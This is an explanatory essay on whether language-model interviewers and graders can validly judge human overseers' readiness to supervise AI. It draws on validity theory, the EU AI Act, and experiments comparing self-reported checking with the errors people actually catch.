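# Can Language Models Validly Assess Readiness to Oversee AI?

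## Readiness to oversee AI and what a valid test must show

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person who can usually influence what the system does or the effects it has. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly this definition and treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. Legislators and companies rely on oversight as a safeguard where AI helps to decide who gets a diagnosis, a job interview or a place at university. The safeguard fails if supervisors cannot tell a bad output from a good one, or if they can but have no way to act on it. Someone should therefore check whether supervisors can do both, and language models (the technology behind chatbots) have made checking cheap. A model can interview staff, score their answers or audit an organisation's documents, and a model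 that does any of these is an AI assessor.

Suppose a caseworker in a town's benefits office uses an AI system that reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it. She approves or overrides each recommendation. A language model interviews her for half an hour about what the system is bad at, what she would do if she suspected a mistake, and when she last overruled it. She answers well, and the model scores the transcript and rates her "ready".

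For that rating to be true, she would have to catch the bad recommendations among the good ones on an ordinary working day, with a queue of files waiting, and her office would have to let her stop the ones she caught. The transcript contains her description of both. Someone who reads "ready" as a fact about her work is assuming that her description matches what happens on the job.

### Competence and readiness

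The rating conflates a quality of the caseworker with a quality of the office. Oversight competence is a person's ability to notice when an AI system's output or action is wrong, judge how serious the error is, and intervene correctly.

The word "correctly" is there because a caseworker who overrides every recommendation will catch every error without being useful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. The overseer can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss errors. Suppose 200 recommendations contain ten mistakes. Two caseworkers each catch eight of them (80%), but one wrongly overrides four sound recommendations and the other overrides sixty. Their false alarm rates are about 2% and 32%, yet a measure that counted only the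 errors caught would rank them as equals.

Organisational readiness is whether an organisation gives its overseers the authority, time, information and procedures they need, and whether these work in practice. It is easy to overlook whether they work in practice. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials at six agencies about how they govern digital projects. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility approved projects at particular moments, such as at launch or when a new kind of data arrived, and the agencies did not generally treat governance as continuing after approval. Staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and saw overseeing imperfect tools as another burden. Six people, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated,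 cannot represent public offices in general. But an office like this could have every approval on file and still have a caseworker with no time to open the applications.

Some faults of this kind would not show up in an interview with any one person. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk of diffused responsibility between two formally designated overseers. Each overseer might still give good answers if interviewed alone.

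### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues identify four conditions an overseer must meet to be able to reduce a risk. *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button or an override that everyone downstream ignores does not provide. *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and to know which action would avert it. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and follow through, which severe lack of sleep or a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on can prevent. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to everyone else's interests. An overseer who met the other three conditions but held a grudge against a group of applicants could use the position to do harm.

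On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the conditions because they regard it as something that makes them more likely to hold. A competent person will tend to acquire the knowledge, keep control and use the available powers well. Even a perfect measurement of the caseworker's competence would therefore not establish whether her oversight is effective.

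Sterz and colleagues sort the things that help or hinder oversight into technical design, individual factors and environment. They do not divide the conditions between the person and the organisation, but applying their categories to the benefits office suggests that the two share responsibility for each condition.

| Condition | The caseworker's part | The part of the office and its system |
|---|---|---|
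| Causal power | Skill in using the override | An override that works, permission to use it, and time before the decision takes effect |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of benefit rules and of the system's weak spots | The applicant's full file, intelligible outputs, and time to read them |
| Self-control | Attention and a fit state of mind | A workload and a job design that a normal person can stay alert through |
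| Fitting intentions | The wish to catch mistakes | Targets and reporting rules that do not penalise overrides |

Causal power depends mostly on the office, since even a skilled caseworker cannot override a system that has no override option. Epistemic access depends about equally on the office and the individual. The employer also affects self-control and fitting intentions, but because these look like private matters, it would be easiest here to blame the individual for what the employer has arranged. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report each time they override may let a doubtful output stand if they fear they could not explain themselves well. Time limits also matter. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers,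 or about 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Interviewing them afterwards about their diligence would have revealed little about the effect of the time limit.

The conditions are also hard to turn into a test because their definitions depend on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues keep these words vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge and control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. This is reasonable in a theory, but it does not provide the pass mark an AI assessor needs to sort people into "ready" and "not ready".

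### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong, undermines several conditions together. Psychologists describe it as using the output in place of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues list it as a hindrance to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and they note that it is especially likely when the system is reliable. If the benefits system is right 98 times in 100, a busy caseworker has good reason to spend her attention elsewhere, and each week without incident reinforces that choice. Some researchers call the eventual result "learned carelessness".

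Automation bias is hard to test for because people can understand it without resisting it. A caseworker can define the term, give an example and explain why it is dangerous, then approve forty recommendations without opening a file. Nobody can tell from her answers whether she does this, which is why experiments that count the errors people miss are such important evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

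The European Union's AI Act covers both sides of the problem in two articles. Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
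- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) presents much the same list as abilities that oversight personnel should have. The legal wording is narrower because it only requires the provider to make these things possible. A provider could arguably do that with a clear manual and a working stop button, regardless of who oversees the system.

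The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses who oversees it. The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence depends on the person, but the employer provides the authority, the support and usually the training, so a deployer could employ an excellent caseworker and still break this rule. Deployers must also monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk within the meaning of the Act, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article specifies how a deployer should establish that someone is competent enough.

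In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers asymmetric. Providers must make awareness of the bias possible, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention it, even though deployers decide how many files a caseworker handles in a day. Awareness is also a modest standard. An interview is quite a good way to find out whether someone is aware of automation bias, so an AI assessor could test for what the Act literally requires and still miss whether that person relies too heavily on the system's output.

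None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were late. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, which include decisions on public benefits and some evaluation of employees. The AI assessor may therefore be a regulated system itself. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The caseworker's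 office may therefore have until 2030 if it already has its system and leaves it unchanged.

The same regulation relaxed employers' related duty on AI literacy. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in any individual. This duty is broader and vaguer than Article 26's requirement that overseers be competent, so it does not set a pass mark either.

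Standards might eventually fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight of AI systems, has a formal draft dated 24 November 2025 (BSI, *BS ISO/IEC 42105*, 2025). The German catalogue lists 16 February 2026 as the end of the public enquiry (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, 2025). The draft offers guidance on controlling and monitoring AI for organisations of all types (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, 2025). A separate European standard is further behind, with a draft for comment from 30 July 2026 (BSI, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summary, it will contain requirements as well as guidance, but it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Even a finished standard may not make testing easy, as Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance criteria for oversight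 are hard to turn into something measurable.

### Validity as a chain of four inferences

Psychologists and educational researchers have studied this general problem for decades. They call the quality a test is meant to measure the construct, which here is oversight competence or organisational readiness. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct and using it for a given decision. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The caseworker's interview could work well for deciding which training course she needs but poorly for deciding whether she can work without a second check.

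Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). He asks test users to write out the steps that lead from a performance to a decision, then look for evidence on each step, especially the doubtful ones. In the benefits office, there are four steps.

**From answer to score.** The caseworker says she would hold the case and ask to see the original file, and the model gives her four points out of five. Trusting that score means assuming that the scoring rules reward the right things and that the model applies them accurately. Experienced overseers could test the second assumption by scoring the same transcript without seeing the model's marks. Any objections they raise to the rules would also test the first.

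**From one score to repeated scores.** Reliability is how far the caseworker's four points would stay the same if she were tested tomorrow, with other questions, a reworded prompt or another model. It limits every later step in the chain. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, the correlation between a score and an outside measure cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.5 for the interview and 0.8 for the outside measure, the ceiling is √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, however good the questions are. High reliability raises this ceiling but does not show that the score measures readiness, since a model that gave the caseworker the same mark a thousand times might be consistently measuring her vocabulary.

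**From score to behaviour at work.** The office needs a criterion, an outside measure against which to check the interview score. An obvious candidate is the share of seeded errors (known mistakes deliberately placed in the system's output) that the overseer catches. If people with high interview scores catch no more of these errors than people with low scores, the interview has failed at its purpose. Linking scores to behaviour is difficult because talking about a wrong recommendation is very different from spotting one in a pile of files. Few studies of AI assessors check scores against oversight performance. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, education and compliance, and has to be applied to oversight with care.

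**From behaviour to decision.** Suppose an office has 100 caseworkers, of whom 70 can catch errors at the level it needs. The interview passes 63 of those 70, and also 15 of the 30 who cannot, so about one in five of the 78 people rated "ready" are not. If the office had treated everyone as ready without an interview, it would have been wrong about 30 in 100. That improvement is probably good enough for allocating places on a training course, but the same error rate is alarming if the office means to abolish the second signature on refusals. The office's own readiness matters as well, because even a correct rating doesn't justify relying on a caseworker if nobody acts on her overrides.

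Strong evidence at one step does not make up for missing evidence at another. This matters especially for AI assessors, because repeating an interview across models and prompts is quick, while following people into their work is slow. A developer could easily collect a lot of evidence that the scores are consistent and almost none on whether the people who earned them catch errors.

### Measuring too much and too little

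One of the two general ways Messick said a score can go wrong is construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. One of the caseworker's colleagues has taken an AI governance course and talks easily about escalation pathways and keeping a human in the loop. Another works in her second language and answers in short, halting sentences, but has a sharp eye for a wrong recommendation. If the first colleague scores higher because of vocabulary, the gap between them is real and repeatable but has nothing to do with oversight. Messick counted it as a fault both when an irrelevant factor makes a test too easy, as it does for the first colleague, and when it makes a test too hard, as it does for the second.

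The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. To oversee an AI system, a caseworker must first notice its errors. An interviewer who asks her "What would you do if the system wrongly refused a claim?" has already pointed out the error, so the question tests only her judgment of how serious it is and her knowledge of the procedure. She could answer perfectly and still fail to recognise a wrongful refusal on her screen. A practical test can have the same gap. If every planted mistake is an arithmetic error, the test doesn't measure whether she would spot a recommendation that is calculated correctly but treats the applicant unfairly.

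Fixing one fault can worsen the other. A multiple-choice quiz would keep eloquence from affecting the score, but it would also leave out most of what an overseer does. Giving the caseworker real files that contain errors would test whether she notices them, but some of the difference between her score and her colleagues' scores would then come from how well each of them knows the test software.

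## What overseers say compared with what they catch

When asked how well she checks the system's recommendations, the caseworker can report only what she knows. If she approves a wrongful refusal and the applicant never appeals, she doesn't find out. She won't mention it if asked about her last mistake, and it gives her no reason to doubt her checking. A better interviewer, whether a person or a language model, can't get this information from her.

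People who use AI every day describe a similar blind spot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users about times they had accepted an AI system's output without checking it closely. Some said they did this on purpose when little was at stake, while others realised it only after something had visibly gone wrong. One started checking more carefully after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. These accounts would miss unintentional lapses that never led to a visible failure.

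### Silent defects in a programming experiment

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed two rounds of three short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an error that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect, a seeded error that passes the checks. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee a correct solution. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in their work.

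In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero, but rerunning the example that came with the task would have shown nothing wrong.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second (one person did nothing on the final task). Fix rates varied greatly with the error. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Because each person faced only two silent defects, the experiment gives much better evidence about people in general than about which of the 36 were good overseers.

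After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence 4 or 5. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it. Between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had performed, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

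Each of these ratings covered a single piece of work that the person had just finished. The interviewer would ask the caseworker to sum up months of decisions, most of which she has probably forgotten, so there is little reason to expect her confidence to be more accurate.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers assertions (statements of what a piece of code should do) written by a language model. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, but reported about the same confidence in both cases. Adding explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

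Programming differs from benefits work in ways that could push the result in either direction. A programmer can test a suspicion in seconds by running the code, but a caseworker usually can't check a person's housing history that quickly. However, a caseworker may know the benefit rules far better than these participants knew Python, since only seven of the 36 called themselves advanced. Some participants also said the tasks felt unimportant, and one would hope caseworkers don't feel that way about refusing benefits.

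### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that are often all called "oversight". *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check it, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the seeded error. Effective oversight is the closest to oversight competence, but it doesn't count false alarms, where people make needless changes to sound code.

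An interview collects perceived oversight directly. It collects behavioural oversight second-hand, through the person's memory, and it does not observe effective oversight at all.

This would matter less if people who checked the agent's work usually found its mistakes. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
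| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check | 65 |
| Checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The biggest drop is between checking at all and checking something relevant. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or telling the agent to check its own work. If an interviewer had asked participants whether they had checked the code themselves, they could truthfully have said yes for more than nine in ten tasks, including 37 of the 43 in which they missed the error. In five tasks, participants produced the evidence that exposed the error but didn't see what it meant.

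The thoroughness ratings were more informative than the confidence ratings, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than they usually did, they tended to have spent longer on the task (a correlation of .26) and run the code more often (.16). People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not reliably check more than people who generally gave themselves low ones. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Participants gave the rating after the task, and finding an error probably makes people feel thorough, which may explain some of that gap.

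So if the caseworker rates her own thoroughness at 4 and her colleague rates his at 3, the office learns almost nothing about which of them checks more. But if she usually rates herself 4 and gives herself a 3 for Friday's files, it might be worth rechecking those files. A single interview doesn't show her usual rating, though the office could establish it by asking her the same short question after every batch.

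Interviewers also ask about experience. Participants who had used AI agents more were no better at fixing silent defects, but those who rated their own Python skill higher tended to fix more of them, with a rank correlation of .34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so these percentages could easily change in a larger sample. Still, the result is a useful exception, because self-ratings are generally unreliable. The skill levels had concrete descriptions, such as being able to read and write simple scripts, and they concerned the subject matter rather than the person's vigilance. If the same holds in a benefits office, an interviewer would learn more by asking a caseworker about benefit rules than about how long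 she has worked with AI.

### Self-rated and tested AI literacy

Far more people have taken part in research on AI literacy, which is roughly the ability to understand, use and critically evaluate AI. AI literacy is closely related to oversight competence, though not the same, and researchers have measured it with both self-ratings and tests. Comparing the ratings with the test results shows how well people judge their own AI literacy.

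*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared self-ratings with test scores and found a pooled correlation of .055, which means self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the differences in scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −.047 to .156, so the true correlation could be zero.

The pooled correlation is less reliable than it looks. All three studies come from one research programme, involve German-speaking adults and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, the Meta AI Literacy Scale. The largest study carries 77% of the weight, and its reported statistics are inconsistent. It reports a correlation of .05 with a p-value of .11, but the p-value should be about .02 for its full sample of 2,131 people. (The reported value would fit a sample of around 1,000, so perhaps not everyone completed both measures, but this is a guess.) Without that study, the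 pooled correlation is .107 and the interval runs from −.747 to .828, which allows for anything from a strong negative to a strong positive correlation. Verí also did not extract every comparison the search found.

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the programme, reports a similar but less stark result. It compared parts of a self-rating questionnaire with parts of a test among 288 teachers. According to Verí, the 12 correlations ranged from .07 to .24. Some teachers overestimated themselves, some underestimated themselves and some were about right, so an interviewer could not correct for the problem by marking everyone down a little.

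Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, developed AICOS, a test of 51 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, how to apply it, its ethics and similar topics. They gave it to 514 adults, who also rated their own abilities on scales from 0 to 10. The correlation between test scores and self-ratings was .04. Given the sample size, the plausible range for the true correlation is about −.05 to .13, so even without the pooled estimate, this study rules out a strong relationship among people like its participants.

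Measurement error does not explain why people's test results had almost no connection to how they rated themselves. The test had a reliability of .83 and the self-rating questionnaire .77, so random error would still have allowed a correlation of up to about .80. Scores on AICOS also correlated at .58 with a selection of questions from two older tests, so people's results were fairly consistent across tests.

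AICOS "predicted" scores on a quiz of five technical questions, with a correlation of .42, but participants took the quiz in the same session. This doesn't show that AICOS would identify good overseers. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only knowledge, which is often weakly related to behaviour.

*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing behaviour, with a 20-question multiple-choice test of knowledge about generative AI. One question describes an AI-written summary of a research paper and asks what to do next. The options include comparing the summary with the original. In a pilot with 200 students, 72% answered this question correctly. The researchers then gave the finished test to 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds. These students also rated their own skill with ChatGPT and answered questions about charts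 of nurses' teamwork with help from a chatbot.

Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better on the chatbot task, after controlling for their self-ratings, their skill at reading charts and their score on a similar task without AI. The figure for self-rated ChatGPT skill was −0.16, not statistically different from zero. This supports asking people questions with right and wrong answers, but only modestly, because the sample was small and the p-value for GLAT was .04. Skill at reading charts mattered more than either, at 0.32, much as Python skill had mattered in the programming experiment. The task measured how well students worked with a chatbot, so it does not show whether they would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

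### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

An interviewer could ask the caseworker about her methods instead of asking her to rate herself. Suppose she truthfully says that when she is unsure about a recommendation, she spends twenty minutes looking into it. Two experiments suggest that this habit may not protect her from the system's mistakes, even though it sounds like good oversight.

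In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

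Participants became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. This still happened in a second wave of the study that offered $15 for every correct answer. Overall, participants got 74% of the questions right, or 73% if they also received research suggestions written by the model. They could have scored 75% by doing no research and agreeing with the model every time.

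Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A person who finds that one claim in the model's argument is true may become surer of its conclusion, even if the mistake lies in another claim. The experiment can't fully rule out another explanation, that some questions were misleading because web pages pointed non-experts towards the wrong answer. A comparison group of ten people who never saw the model's answers also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people who did see them. But two more of the ten did very badly, and the researchers did not assign people to this group at random, so it is weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer does harm.

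In their other experiment, 192 people each discussed four such questions directly with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, again below the model's own 75%. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Those are the questions that matter for oversight, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned.

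Participants in this experiment also took tests of general reasoning. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (.25) and with the ability to judge logical arguments (.15). It did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. Logic puzzles would probably be a poor way for an AI assessor to measure how well the caseworker oversees AI.

Both experiments used models from 2023, so these accuracy figures would not hold for current systems. Catching a model's mistakes may well be harder now. Participants who answered correctly when the model was wrong had often got it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

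### Questions that make a person reason through a case

Almost everything so far counts against questions that ask people to judge their own confidence, thoroughness or skill. An interviewer can also ask people to do some of the work of oversight. Instead of asking a caseworker "How good are you at spotting the system's mistakes?", the interviewer could describe an application that the system has recommended refusing, then ask what she would look at first and what she would expect to find there if the system were wrong. An assessor could mark parts of her answer as right or wrong.

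The programming experiment gives some reason to think this would help. When people missed an error, it was usually because they hadn't thought of a check that could expose it, and sometimes because they misread the result. They rarely skipped checking altogether. An interviewer can ask about both problems with questions that have good and bad answers, such as "What would you type in to find out whether this program handles refunds properly?" and "What can you conclude from this result?"

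The interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held after the experiment show how the difference might appear in what overseers say. One participant ran the tests and, when everything passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example did not cover one of the requirements, tested that requirement and found that the code failed. Both could have called themselves thorough, but only the second could say what the example left unchecked. But the researchers chose these two quotations to illustrate their findings. They did not have anyone score all 36 accounts without knowing the results, then check whether the scores predicted who had fixed the defects.

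Evidence also suggests that questions about specific habits work better than questions about general ability. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed a 13-item questionnaire on how people verify AI output, how motivated they are to understand it and how much they reflect on using it. People with higher scores did more checking in a fact-checking task with a chatbot and judged claims more accurately. The questionnaire still relies on self-report, and at least some of the effects were small. For example, answers about verification explained only about 3% of the differences in how well people used the evidence in front of them. However, the results show that the near-zero correlations for AI literacy do not apply to all self-reports.

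Realistic scenarios also have some support. Verí, who proposes a workplace test battery that includes them, cites a 2025 preprint by Bogart and colleagues from a US Navy robotics training programme. The preprint found that a job simulation revealed more about trainees' applied AI literacy than general tests did. However, the trainees had to carry out a task, not just talk through one.

Even a good case question alerts the person to a possible error. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in that second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a person's ability to find errors depends heavily on whether something has just reminded her to look, and an interview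 about the AI system's mistakes is a strong reminder. The caseworker might reason well about a suspicious refusal in the morning and approve an identical one that afternoon, after sixty sound recommendations in a row.

None of these studies had people reason through cases in an interview and then counted the seeded errors they caught in their work. Until one does, a bad answer to a case question probably deserves more weight than a good one. If a caseworker can't say what would reveal a wrongful refusal even when the interviewer has told her to look for one, she is unlikely to find it unprompted. A good answer shows only that she could find it if she looked. But a bad answer isn't conclusive, because someone who spots errors well but explains them poorly might also give one, then quickly pick out the faulty file when she sees it.

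## How AI-led interviews work and what they predict

An expert would need a lot of time to ask every caseworker about realistic cases and follow up on vague answers. A language model can interview many people this way at once. The main trials so far come from job interviews and university exams.

### From job description to report

The recruitment platform micro1 runs a fairly typical system. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes its inputs and outputs, but the company keeps its prompts private. The software turns an employer's job description into a list of skills and an interview plan. The model asks an opening question about each skill, then generates follow-ups from the candidate's answers to assess how deeply the candidate understands the skill, how they have used it and how they approach problems. The conversation takes 30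 to 40 minutes, and candidates for technical jobs also do a short coding task.

A language model then rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior" using the transcript and the code. The recruiter gets a report with these ratings, an overall score out of 100, an automated proctoring score and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters rarely open the link, so in practice they see the ratings instead of the conversation.

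The benefits office might advertise for someone who can "review AI recommendations and escalate concerns". The software could turn that into a skill called "critical evaluation of AI output", ask the caseworker about a time she disagreed with the system, and follow up with "What made you suspicious?" These questions are reasonable, but if the job description doesn't mention that she has to find a few wrongful refusals among hundreds of sound decisions, the interview probably won't cover it, and careful scoring can't make up for that omission.

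### Updating probabilities after each answer

*Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) provides the code for an AI interviewing system and explains how it arrives at its ratings. An interviewer asks the questions, and a judge estimates the candidate's level on each quality in a rubric (a marking guide), such as autonomy or programming ability. Both run on GPT-5. The candidate would not normally see the judge's estimates. In the tests, each quality had written descriptions of a low, a medium and a high level.

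The judge gives every level a probability:

p(z_d = ℓ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ, R)

Here z_d is the candidate's true level on quality d, ℓ is one of the three levels, x₀ is the CV, x₁ to xₜ are the exchanges so far, and R is the rubric. The judge, GPT-5, starts by assigning each level a probability of one third. It revises these probabilities after reading the CV and again after each answer, adding a written reason. Although the notation comes from Bayesian statistics, GPT-5 writes the new probabilities after reading the evidence and its previous ones, without calculating them from a formula.

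Suppose the rubric includes "notices errors", and after reading the caseworker's CV the judge assigns probabilities of 0.30 to low, 0.50 to medium and 0.20 to high. The caseworker then describes overturning a refusal because the system had counted a lodger's wages as the applicant's income, and the judge revises the probabilities to 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40. Stuart and colleagues measure this change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences: ½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. They then average the distance over all the qualities in the rubric. In their simulated interviews, the average change fell from 0.062 after the first answer to 0.021 after the twelfth, which they interpret as growing confidence. The change could also shrink if the judge settled early on a wrong estimate and later answers did little to correct it.

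They therefore also tested the judge's behaviour by inserting invented exchanges into interviews and checking how the probabilities moved. If an applicant merely boasted, no probability should have shifted by more than 0.04. The judge passed all of these tests, whereas a version that couldn't see its previous figures passed only 2%. That version also failed almost every time the new answer was irrelevant or repetitive, so its probabilities seem to have been unstable in general rather than especially sensitive to boasting. The better judge was less reliable when a later answer showed that the applicant had played a smaller part in a middling achievement than it first appeared, and withdrew credit in only half of these tests. A caseworker who says "we caught it" and later mentions that a colleague spotted the problem might keep some credit she hasn't earned.

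For the main test, GPT-5 also played the applicants. Stuart and colleagues paired each of 30 real, anonymised CVs with six ability profiles, making 180 simulated interviews of 12 questions each. The judge's final estimates pointed to the correct profile 76.1% of the time. With the CV alone, the figure was 16.7%, the same as guessing among six. In a smaller trial, an interviewer that could see the judge's probabilities when choosing questions did about as well as one that could see only the CV, the rubric and the conversation, so the researchers used the simpler one.

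The 76.1% is hard to translate into a figure for real people. The simulated applicants had the rubric in their instructions, so they wrote answers to fit the descriptions the judge used for marking. The researchers told them to show their level through examples rather than state it, which would have made the task less trivial. But a real caseworker hasn't read the descriptions, may be better or worse at explaining herself than at her job, and may claim more than she can do. Stuart and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation probably misses this kind of overclaiming.

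Simulated interviewees are more useful for checking how an interviewer behaves. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares simulated studies with human studies that used the same AI interviewers and topics. Simulated and human results correlated at 0.95 on how much of the interview guide an interviewer covered, but at 0.67 on the interviewee's overall experience. A developer could reasonably use simulation to check whether an interviewer skips questions, but these correlations don't measure how accurately it judges people.

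### AI-run oral examinations

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) tested a chat-based exam at the University of Illinois, first on simulated students and then on real ones. Their system also has two parts, a hidden evaluator and an interviewer. The evaluator has the rubric and reference answers, tracks what the student has covered, and instructs the interviewer to probe further or move on. The interviewer should never receive the answers, so a student can't get it to reveal them.

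Students get full credit for points they raise after a general question, but only partial credit for points they need a specific question to reach. The same distinction would be valuable for assessing oversight, since thinking of the right check is often the hard part. An interviewer who asks a caseworker "Did you compare the income figure with the payslips?" can't find out whether she would have thought of that check herself.

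Challen and Zilles created 11 simulated students, including one who confidently made things up, and examined them on an invented scientific method so that the underlying model couldn't draw on real knowledge. After revisions, every simulated student got the intended grade and the system passed all 619 automatic checks. The evaluator could catch the fabricator because it had reference material to compare the answers with, but it would have none for checking a caseworker's account of a recent refusal.

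With real students, the live evaluator gave full credit for ideas that the interviewer's follow-ups had drawn out, a problem the simulations had missed. In an AI literacy course, 11 students completed 41 attempts, and the system graded 40 of them. When a different model re-graded the finished transcripts, it gave the same grade in only 35% of cases, though 80% were within one grade. It gave the top grade twice, while the original system had given it 20 times. Re-grading with the original model produced similar disagreement, so the choice of model wasn't the main cause.

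The researchers then added a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing. The system gave this student the highest grade, although the rubric allowed the second-highest at most. The evaluator had included terms from the reference answers in its guidance to the interviewer, which passed them on to the student. These results do not establish the students' correct grades. When Challen and Zilles independently marked ten of the transcripts, they agreed exactly on six.

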